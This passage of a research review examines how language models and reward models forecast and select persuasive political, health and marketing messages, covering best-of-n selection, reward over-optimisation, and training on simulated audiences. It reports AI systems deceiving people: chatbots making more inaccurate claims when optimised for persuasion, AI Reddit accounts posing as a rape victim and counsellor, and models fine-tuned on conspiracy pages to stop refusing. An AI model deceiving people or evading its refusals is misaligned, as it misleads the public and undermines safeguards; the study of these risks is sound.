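Noise limits measured accuracy here too, because each delta is one person's reaction on one occasion. A reply that failed with one poster might have persuaded most others, and a perfect judge of average persuasiveness would get that pair wrong. The true accuracy could therefore be higher than 65%. But each pair contained one success and one failure, so neither study tested whether a model can find the best of several successful replies.

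Labruna and colleagues also used data that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, in which people rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Their neural network predicted readers' responses with a typical error of 0.82 points, compared with around 1.5 for language models that were simply asked for a prediction. But unlike the prompted models, the network had learned from 2,757 examples what responses usually look like, so it could have had a lower error even if it couldn't tell a persuasive argument from a weak one.

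### Ranking writers is easier than ranking texts

AI judges look better when researchers average their verdicts over many texts. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) had language models choose the better of two debate arguments and explain their choice. Crowd workers then compared 204 pairs of these explanations for persuasiveness, and GPT-4 also judged the explanations. The published averages for seven of the models imply a correlation of 0.93 between GPT-4's scores and the workers'.

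Even then, GPT-4's scores separated the top models less clearly than the workers' scores did. The workers gave Llama2-70B-chat 7.0 and the runner-up 5.7. GPT-4 also put Llama2-70B-chat first, but with 6.2 against 6.0 for a different runner-up. Averaging many texts from each model also removes much of the noise that makes a single text hard to judge, an advantage that a campaign choosing one message doesn't have. The outcome was again perceived persuasiveness, and the texts were explanations of a choice rather than the debate arguments themselves.

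Elaraby and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 could recognise persuasive debate arguments as well as crowd workers. But members of the public were poor at forecasting the effects of political messages, so matching crowd workers may not be enough to predict which arguments will persuade.

Bamberger and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini as a judge of arguments about plastics by removing one person at a time and measuring how often that person, and the AI judge, agreed with the remaining people. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84% of these comparisons. It was more accurate when people agreed more strongly, which happened mostly in pairs of arguments it had earlier scored far apart. It is therefore least helpful for choosing between two excellent arguments.

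### Smoking messages and digital twins

Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, tested the messages with the highest scores. They used data from 301 young American smokers, who had each rated ten of 124 messages on content and on how much the messages would help with cravings and quitting. They did not measure whether the messages changed anyone's smoking.

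Language models given a message and a description of a smoker predicted the smoker's exact rating of the message, on a five-point scale, at most 39% of the time. Simple statistical models with no information about the message did about as well. "Digital twins", language models that also received seven of the smoker's earlier ratings, were correct at most 49% of the time. When the researchers reduced the scale to positive, neutral and negative, the best twins were correct 66% to 75% of the time.

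Han and colleagues then selected the five to 25 messages with the highest predicted ratings. People had rated these messages higher than randomly chosen ones, and less than half a point below the messages with the highest human ratings. That gap may exaggerate the twins' errors because each message had only about 24 ratings, so luck could have raised the highest human ratings (the winner's curse). If all 124 messages were equally good and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the top five would still average nearly half a point above the rest.

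The twins could also look too good because some smokers give high ratings to everything, and a twin can learn this from their earlier answers. A message that happened to reach several of these smokers would get high predicted and real ratings, whatever its quality. Most of the twins' improvement came from the smokers' past ratings, so this could explain part of their lead over random choice. A fairer test would have every twin score every message, then show the winning messages to new smokers.

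Digital twins may also work less well in other settings. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports on a study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

### What a weak forecast is worth

The best case for using language models is that their forecasts cost almost nothing, while testing messages on people can be expensive. This holds even if the models can't find the single best message. Suppose a model's forecasts have a within-experiment correlation of 0.3 with the true effects. If those effects vary as much as those of the 2018 advertisements in the Swayable archive, testing each message on about 31 people would be equally informative. If they vary as little as those of the 2020 presidential advertisements, matching the forecasts would take about 535 people per message. For 100 drafts, that would mean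 more than 53,000 participants, or about $134,000 at the prices in the earlier simulation.

With the 2020 presidential spread, choosing the top-scoring draft of 100 would still add only about a quarter of a point to the average effect. A model also might not maintain a correlation of 0.3 when the messages differ so little.

Forecasts can be combined with other evidence. If two sources each have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of about 0.41. According to Bickley, the *Nature* study found that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. A campaign could use the combined forecast to shortlist arguments for testing.

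People with harmful aims could also use language models to predict which messages will persuade. Bickley notes that the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still agree to rank them, so safeguards that only block writing them would not prevent this use.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may forecast better. GPT-5.5's 59% on Change My View is a reason for caution, but predicting one forum user's reaction is a different task from predicting an average effect. For a message writer, the most important test would measure within-experiment accuracy at predicting attitude change from new messages. Researchers would record a current model's scores for many drafts on one issue, then randomly assign people to read one of the ten top-scoring drafts,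 the best message from earlier tests, or nothing. With 5,000 people reading the top-scoring drafts and 5,000 reading the earlier message, the experiment could reliably detect an average difference of about 1.4 points.

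## AI replies chosen by a learned persuasion score

Most of the language models in those forecasting studies were not trained specifically on how people react to persuasive messages. In the Levers study of British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on tens of thousands of such reactions and used it to choose a chatbot's replies, which led people to change their attitudes more. This is the best evidence that choosing texts by a fitted model's score can raise measured persuasion.

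### How the reward model chose replies

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from an experiment in which language models discussed political issues with people. They trained it to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. Researchers call a model that scores text this way a reward model.

In two later experiments, a chatbot drafted several replies at each turn, 12 in one experiment and 20 in the other. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n selection. Other participants, chosen at random, talked to the same chatbot without this selection.

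The researchers also tried a simpler method, fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. They trained the chatbot to imitate 9,270 conversations after which people had changed their attitudes more than their initial views and backgrounds would predict. They tested both methods, separately and together, on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model that anyone can download and modify. They tested only selection with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which their developers had already trained extensively.

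### What selection added

| Method | Change in persuasive effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, selected replies | +2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Open models, fine-tuned on successful conversations | +0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
| Developers' models, best of 12 replies | −0.08 | −1.05 to 0.88 |
| Developers' models, best of 20 replies | +0.80 | 0.33 to 1.26 |
| Developers' models, weighted average of both experiments | +0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |

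The open models had an average effect of 7.3 points without either method, so selection made them about a third more persuasive. The developers' models started at 9.8 points and gained about 6%. The gap between their results in the two experiments could be due to chance, since the first experiment had far fewer participants for these models.

Longer conversations don't explain the gain, since those with selected replies were slightly shorter. Dropouts don't explain it either. In the 12-reply experiment, 4.1% of people talking to developers' models with selection left before giving their final opinion, compared with 2.8% without it. Counting everyone who left as having kept their original opinion reduced the gains only to 2.22 points for open models and 0.56 for developers' models.

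The smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, improved most. Its effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points, the 51% increase reported in the study's abstract. The version with 405 billion parameters rose from 7.64 to 9.76. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, says that selection made the small model match or exceed much larger frontier models. In the same experiment, the small model did exceed GPT-4o, which had an effect of 8.55 points, but not GPT-4.5, which had an effect of 11.44.

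Calling the system small is also misleading, because a version of GPT-4o scored every draft. Kobi Hackenburg, the lead author, says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems." But fine-tuning alone raised the small model's effect only to 6.72 points. The rest of the improvement depended on the much larger reward model and its training data, which came from an experiment with 29,560 participants. The raw conversations are not public. Copying the method would therefore require similar data and a model able to learn from it, and nobody has shown that a small open model could score drafts as well.

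### Why imitating successful conversations gained so little

The winner's curse may explain much of why fine-tuning gave a disappointing result. Each conversation involved one person, whose attitude could shift for many reasons besides the chatbot's skill. The published standard errors imply that people's final answers had a standard deviation of about 15 points after adjusting for their initial answers. The true persuasiveness of the conversations probably varies much less.

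Suppose the conversations' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between a conversation's result and its true effect would then be about 2/15, or 0.13. The researchers picked roughly the top quarter of results, which on average lie 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. These conversations would look 19 points better than average, but their true effects would be only about 0.3 points better (0.13 × 2 × 1.27). A chatbot that imitated them perfectly would gain about that much, which is close to the 0.26 points the researchers measured.

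The reward model could partly avoid this problem because it was trained on failures as well as successes. If a kind of reply appears in thousands of conversations, chance differences in how individuals react to it partly cancel out.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to the fine-tuned chatbots. The researchers gave each of the other open chatbots one of eight persuasion strategies, but gave the fine-tuned ones none. In that experiment, the eight strategies were on average about half a point better than simply telling a chatbot to be persuasive, so the fine-tuned chatbots may have had a disadvantage of about that size.

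### Why similar replies limit the gain

Selection can't achieve much if all the drafts are about equally good. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' models gained less because their extensive training may make their replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. In the formula for the top scorer, more consistent replies mean a smaller τ, the spread of the drafts' true effects.

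Choosing the highest-scoring of n drafts gains ρτ times the expected maximum of n standard normals, which is 1.63 for 12 drafts. Suppose the effects of a reply's drafts on the person's final attitude have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.5 points and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 with the reward model's scores. One choice then gains 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.63, or 0.41 points. The open chatbots sent about six messages per conversation, so if the gains add up, the total is 2.4 points, close to the measured 2.32.

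With the same values of ρ and τ, the developers' models should have gained about 3.2 points by choosing from 20 candidates for each of nearly seven messages. They gained 0.80, so ρτ must have been only about a quarter as large. Generating more candidates would hardly help, because going from 12 to 20 raises the expected top score only from 1.63 to 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.

Either factor could be responsible. The drafts might differ with a standard deviation of 0.13 points instead of 0.5, or they might differ as much as before but the reward model's correlation might have fallen to 0.13. To support the first explanation, the researchers compared how widely the reward model's scores varied among each chatbot's drafts. But if the scores are well calibrated, their standard deviation equals ρτ, the product of the two factors. A narrow spread therefore predicts a small gain but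 doesn't show whether the drafts were alike or the reward model failed to detect their differences.

About two-thirds of the persuasive conversations in the first experiment were with GPT-4o's August 2024 version, so the reward model should have been especially good at scoring that version's replies. Yet selection changed its effect by −0.15 points in one experiment and +0.27 in the next, where GPT-4.5 gained 1.27. This suggests a lack of variety among the drafts more than inaccurate scoring, although the difference between the two models' gains could be due to chance. A better test would send people randomly chosen drafts and check whether the reward model predicts their reactions equally well for each chatbot.

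People differ more in persuasiveness than one chatbot's drafts do, and choosing the most persuasive people seems to help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament, held before the main experiments, in which 1,154 members of the British public competed over four rounds to change strangers' minds by text. Roughly the top tenth then took part in a new experiment, where they had an effect of 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for people who had not been through the tournament. Some of the difference may be due to better pay and about three hours of practice rather than selection.

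### Would a wider choice of replies work better?

Every draft in a conversation followed the same strategy. If a chatbot's instructions were to tell stories, the reward model could choose only the best story, even if a statistic would have worked better. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think their result is probably a lower bound on what selection can achieve. Allowing drafts from all eight strategies would add the differences between strategies to the differences within each one:

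τ² (all drafts) = τ² (within a strategy) + τ² (between strategies)

A larger τ means a larger gain over the average draft, but a campaign would want to improve on its best strategy. In the 20-reply experiment, chatbots told to provide facts and evidence were about 3 points more persuasive than the average of the eight strategies. Once a campaign uses that instruction, most drafts written under the other seven would be less persuasive than its current replies. Including them would help only if another strategy sometimes suits the moment better, such as telling a story after someone mentions a sick relative. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

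The reported gains are also averages over the eight strategies, so they don't show how much selection adds to the best one.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

With selected replies, the open chatbots made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation (interval 1.00 to 1.31), and the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points (interval 1.31 to 3.13). A language model with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted ratings above 50 as accurate. In a check on 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

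The loss of accuracy matters more because the number of claims also rises. Conversations in that experiment averaged about five claims. If 80% of five claims are accurate, one is inaccurate. With 6.15 claims and 77.8% accuracy, about 1.4 are inaccurate, an increase of more than a third.

The size of the drop in accuracy is somewhat uncertain because the figures leave out the quarter of conversations that contained no checkable claims. Choosing replies by score led chatbots to make more claims, so it probably also changed which conversations the researchers could include.

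False claims don't seem to explain why the selected replies were more persuasive. In another part of the experiment, the researchers told the larger Llama model that it could invent evidence. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a chatbot making more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones.

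The extra claims also account for only a small part of the gain, despite the study's emphasis on information. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model may have given higher scores to claims that were unusually relevant to the person, or to qualities unrelated to facts.

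Greater persuasion also doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Selection had no clear effect on accuracy in the developers' models. In the 20-reply experiment, the change was −0.30 points, with an interval from −1.08 to 0.47. Fine-tuning the open models on successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 points. If the effects of fine-tuning and selection add, an open chatbot with both would be about 2.7 points more accurate than the original. It would also be at least as persuasive as one with selection alone, since the two Llama models had effects of 9.07 and 9.93 points with both methods. Part of the accuracy gain may have come from leaving out the strategy instructions, because the instruction to use facts made several other models less accurate.

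### Later experiments

Two studies from 2026 extend this work, but neither repeats the experiment with selected replies. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to report the opposite result. The researchers trained the smaller Llama model first on conspiracy web pages, to stop it from refusing requests to persuade, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments, to make it favour the more persuasive one. They then showed 835 Americans texts on ten issues. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model, while training on pairs added only 0.03.

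Imitation probably worked there because the model had been trained on conspiracy pages, so it had more to gain from learning to write ordinary arguments than a competent chatbot does. The pairs were noisy, since each compared the rating changes recorded for two arguments, and they came from the same data as the previous stage. With about 167 people per group, the result for pairs is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations. This method also changed how the model writes, whereas the Levers reward model chose among finished drafts.

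GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones in the American experiment. In the Levers study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, so the American experiment may have used weaker texts or a less sensitive measure.

In their 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed newer AI models to use facts and evidence instead of choosing replies with a reward model. The models were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite debaters (interval 3.1 to 6.1). Limiting the AI to replies of human length and speed reduced its effect by 4.2 points. A reward model could produce the same advantage by favouring longer replies, which usually contain more information.

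Without the limit, the AI's effect was about 14 points, higher than any model achieved with selected replies in the Levers study. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the debaters had chosen issues on which they expected to be persuasive. But newer models may have made selection less valuable, either because they already write the kind of reply that selection would favour or because their drafts are even more alike.

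### Why selection worked here and not for vegan arguments

| | Vegan arguments | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to fit the model | 5,180 choices | 56,283 conversations |
| Outcome | Which argument people found more convincing | Change in attitude |
| What the selected texts had to beat | Some of the highest-scoring existing arguments | Ordinary replies from the same chatbot |
| Selected texts each person received | One per comparison | About six or seven in a conversation |

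The baseline is probably the most important difference. Selected replies only had to beat what the chatbot would normally have written, and any score with some accuracy can pick replies that do so if the drafts differ. AutoPersuade's model succeeded in a similar comparison, where people preferred ordinary arguments that contained more of its best theme. It failed when the new arguments had to beat strong originals, and the reward model was not tested that way.

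The nearest equivalent is the result for the most persuasive chatbot in the Levers study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Selecting its replies with the reward model raised its effect from 11.76 to 12.74 points, and the published standard errors imply an interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.8 points for the gain. So the reward model probably made conversations more persuasive on average, even for this chatbot. Nobody checked whether the draft it chose was the most persuasive of the 20, and with a correlation of 0.5 it usually would not be.

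Choosing repeatedly also helped. In the earlier calculation, choosing each of six replies from 12 drafts gained 2.4 points. Choosing one of 12 finished conversations with the same accuracy would gain only 1.0 points, because the good and bad replies within each conversation would partly cancel out. A chatbot can also respond to what the person has just said. Advertisements and leaflets have neither advantage. The UK AI Security Institute notes, however, that people may not choose to have long political conversations with AI outside an experiment.

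The larger dataset must have made the reward model more accurate, but by less than one would expect from the number of observations. A single person's change of attitude is a very noisy measure of how persuasive a conversation was, and the chatbots discussed hundreds of issues, while the vegan arguments were all about one.

Selection's success is more meaningful for anyone who wants to change minds because it was measured in attitudes. That measure doesn't explain why selection succeeded, though, since both studies tested their models on the same kind of outcome the models were trained to predict. How long the extra change lasts is unknown. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, but that experiment didn't include selected replies. If the selected replies' extra 2.32 points faded at the same rate, a little under one point would be left.

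The chatbot's opening message would be a good test of whether a reward model can pick a more persuasive message than the best one already known. The chatbot writes it before the person has said anything, so researchers can show the same message to thousands of people. They could test many openings to find the best, then use new participants to compare it with the one the reward model picks from a fresh set of drafts.

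## Training text generators on simulated audiences and AI judges

The Levers study used its reward model to choose among replies that a chatbot had already written. Researchers can also use a score to train the generator itself. Each round of training makes high-scoring texts more common, and the next round starts from there. The generator can eventually write texts that it would almost never have produced before training and that are unlike any that people rated to fit the score. The score's errors are likely to be largest for these texts, and training rewards a text that the score overrates just as much as one that persuades.

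### When the score rises but the texts get worse

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Using human judges would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then pushed a text generator towards high proxy scores while tracking the gold reward.

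They measured how far the generator's output had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new texts, of the logarithm of how much more likely each text has become. For best-of-n selection it has an exact formula. Let u be a draft's rank by score, from 0 for the worst possible draft to 1 for the best. Choosing the best of n makes a draft of rank u more likely by a factor of n × u^(n−1). The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n among the winners, so:

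KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this quantity, the gold reward followed a simple curve:

gold reward = d(α − βd)

The first part, αd, is the gain from choosing better texts, and the second, βd², is the loss from choosing texts that the proxy overrates. Because the loss grows with the square of d, it eventually exceeds the gain. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

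As an invented example, take α = 1 and β = 0.3, and suppose the proxy score rises by 1.2 for every unit of d:

| Drafts, n | Distance, d | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.9 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.8 | 0.16 |

The best choice was 43 drafts, and with about 180,000 the whole gain would be gone. Someone who watched only the proxy score would miss this loss, because that score rises steadily all the way down the table.

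Gao and colleagues proposed the curve based on results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. They attribute the proxy's errors mainly to answers unlike its training data, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the generator to make high-scoring texts more likely, follows a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d). It moved the generator much further than the other method did for the same gain. But the two methods looked similar when compared at the same proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

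### What later work adds

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a generator directly on pairs of better and worse texts, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The curve that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

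Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a given amount of data can take a generator. Their argument resembles the earlier formula for the top scorer. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M texts. If the texts' true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the comparisons say nothing about any other text, so the best strategy is to pick the best text among those 2M. The gain therefore has a ceiling:

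gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of texts that would suit any one prompt. The generator's distance from its starting point should grow only as fast as log(pM). Moving less wastes data, and moving more risks over-optimisation.

They tested this with a much larger gold model than the one in the 2022 study, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. The peak gold reward rose roughly in line with √log M, which grows very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The theory also ignores what a reward model can learn about one text from a similar one.

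Other researchers have delayed the fall by lowering the scores of texts about which the reward model is uncertain, or by combining several reward models so that a text can't come out on top because of one model's mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that both methods help. However, all of these curves come from experiments in which an AI model supplied the true reward, and Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work. Nobody has yet drawn such a curve for persuasive effects on people.

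### Simulated customers, voters and social media users

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to this by training models to win over simulated audiences. The title refers to gaining a competitive advantage by sacrificing honesty and safety. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to pitch products, write statements for election candidates, and post about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

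GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who chose between two versions of each text. The audience members had short fictional biographies, and El and Zou print two as examples, one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and one for an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou trained the models on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience members' comments.

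Another model, GPT-4o, then looked for misleading content. In sales, it looked for deceptive claims. In the other two tasks, "disinformation" meant any figure that was not in the source. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
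| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The study's abstract makes the trade-off look more dramatic than the detailed results do. For example, it reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.3% to 2.6% of Llama's pitches. GPT-4o checked 1,024 pitches from each version of the model three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 from the untrained model and 28, 26 and 26 from the trained one, so the whole difference came from the first check. The sales and deception figures also come from different training methods. The method behind the 6.3-point gain in sales raised deceptive claims by only 5.7%. The abstract's figures for elections likewise combine one model's gain in votes with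 the other model's rise in disinformation.

Qwen's social media posts provide much stronger evidence. The number with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, and the three checks nearly agreed. Most of the other changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance. For example, the same untrained Llama model invented figures in 7.8% of its posts in this set of experiments and 5.9% in a second set.

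That second set used audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, win rates rose at least as much, but the harms were less consistent. Populist language in election statements increased for both models with both training methods, as it had with the first audience. Election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. So training on an audience's choices can make a model less truthful, but how much depends on the model, the task and who is in the audience.

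### One test with real people

El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, and only those from Llama trained with text feedback. They showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to two groups of participants. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the 55.9% that the simulation had predicted.

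The close match is partly luck. El and Zou treated every choice as independent, which gives an interval of about 53% to 59%. If the true win rate varied between products with a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would widen to about 51% to 61%. People probably did prefer the trained descriptions, but the advantage could be much smaller or larger than in the simulation. No real voters or social media users took part, so the paper's conclusion that the gains transfer to real audiences rests on one model and one task, which measured choices between product descriptions rather than purchases.

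Deception can't explain most of the advantage. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as deceptive. If those pitches had won every comparison instead of half, they would have added 1.3 percentage points to the win rate, out of a lead of 6.2. A seller could therefore probably have removed the flagged pitches and kept most of the gain.

The test also doesn't show that training on simulated audiences is safe from over-optimisation, because El and Zou optimised very little. They chose only once, between two versions. A model that copied the winners perfectly would have moved by a KL divergence of only log 2 − 1/2, or 0.19, compared with 2.8 at the peak in the invented example. On any curve of that kind, the score and the true value still rise together this early. Training for many more rounds could give a very different result.

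### Tweets scored by an "Oracle"

In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on real reactions instead of simulated ones, but used an AI judge to evaluate it. They collected pairs of similar tweets that the same company had posted within 45 days, one of which had received many more likes. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model to turn the weaker tweet into a stronger one. In their benchmark, PersuasionBench, and its accompanying contest, they ranked the results with an "Oracle", another model trained to predict likes.

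The Oracle ranked the trained model above GPT-4. On two kinds of task, it also ranked the model above the more popular human tweets, by 2 and 14 points on the Elo scale used in chess. A 14-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, so this is hardly evidence that the model writes better than the best humans. The Oracle was also trained on the same kind of data as the generator, plus the test tweets. It picked the more popular of two real tweets about 81% of the time, but that doesn't show how accurate it was on tweets written to score well.

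The study's human data don't show whether people preferred the tweets the model had written. The data come from people who rated AI-written captions for social media posts, and from Anthropic's experiment on arguments. Singh and colleagues used both to check whether their model could predict people's reactions. Rewriting also helped popular tweets least, according to the Oracle's scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lowered the scores of popular tweets, and the trained model raised them less than it raised the scores of weaker tweets.

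### The Reddit experiment

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested an AI judge's choices on real people without telling them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on Change My View. According to their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, language models drafted 16 replies to each post. An AI judge compared the drafts in a knockout tournament, and the researchers reviewed the winner before posting it.

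They assigned posts at random to three versions of the system, and counted how often a comment earned a delta, the forum's award for changing someone's view:

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, given only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, also given the poster's inferred personal characteristics | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
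| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

All three versions used the tournament, so the experiment didn't test whether the judge helped. Testing that would have required a fourth group of posts that received a randomly chosen draft. The tournament may have added little. If the judge picked the better of two drafts 60% of the time, roughly what AI judges have managed on this forum, the best of the 16 drafts would have won all four rounds 13% of the time, compared with 6% if the draft had been picked at random.

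The low result for the model trained on successful comments fits the Levers finding that imitating successful conversations gained little. But that version used only GPT-4o, while the others drew on three different models, so the low result may not be due to the training.

The comparison with people is also weak, because the researchers randomised posts between the AI versions, not between AI and human writers. They also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had later deleted them, which could bias the results if deletion was related to how the discussion went. The AI accounts could also invent experiences that made them seem authoritative. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter,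 among others.

These false identities were one reason for the outcry when the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The posters had not consented, the forum banned AI-generated comments, and the researchers had used a language model to infer people's age, ethnicity and politics from their posting history. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone.

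The university's ethics committee had warned beforehand that the study would be "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and responsibility lay with the researchers. The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. But Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The figures above therefore come from a preliminary abstract that was never fully published.

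### Better simulators or fresh human data?

The main objection to training on a simulated audience is that the generator learns what the simulator responds to, which may not be what people respond to. El and Zou raise this objection themselves. A simulated audience may give higher scores to texts written in its own style, so a model could improve its score by copying that style. It may also miss invented facts, whereas real people can check a seller's claims and punish false ones.

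One reply is that simulators are improving. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), simulated listeners told to resist persuasion gave biased and repetitive answers, so the researchers dropped the instructions. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) proposes simulating listeners with individual personalities. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates listeners whose opinions can move back and forth during a conversation. It estimates the listener's beliefs after every turn from the model's internal probabilities, so the generator gets feedback on each reply as well as on the outcome.

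More detailed feedback makes training more efficient, but it also helps a generator find the simulator's mistakes faster. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, report that reinforcement learning made small models significantly more persuasive in simulated environments. Liu and colleagues also examined how well their results carry over to other simulated listeners. That can reveal whether a generator has learned one model's quirks, but not whether it has learned to exploit mistakes that the simulators share, and on Change My View, language models agreed with each other considerably more than with people.

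The objection is much weaker if people let AI assistants shop for them. The seller then has to persuade a language model, so training on simulated customers trains the text generator on the kind of audience it will actually face.

For human audiences, fresh human data are a better remedy, because they can correct the score for the texts the generator now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated that, with reinforcement learning, retraining the reward model on such data at k evenly spaced points would raise the final gold reward by βd log k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Retraining also does not reduce the ordinary noise in the reward model.

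How practical it is to collect human feedback during training depends on what researchers measure. Detecting that people prefer new texts 56% of the time takes about 550 independent choices, which a researcher can collect after every round of training. Detecting a one-point difference in attitude change takes nearly 10,000 people per group if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Developers who want frequent human feedback will therefore be tempted to collect preferences, which will train the generator to write texts that people find convincing, whether or not those texts change their minds.

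## News headlines: combining a model with live tests

News websites can get fresh human feedback on headlines at almost no cost by showing different headlines to different visitors and counting the clicks within hours. Researchers therefore have more data on headlines than on any other kind of message, and can study what happens when they use live results to correct a model's scores.

### The Upworthy archive

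Upworthy is an American publisher whose stories spread widely on Facebook in 2013. Its editors wrote several "packages" of headline and image for each article and tested them on visitors to the site. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results of every test from January 2013 to April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, which covers 32,487 tests, 150,817 packages, 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks.

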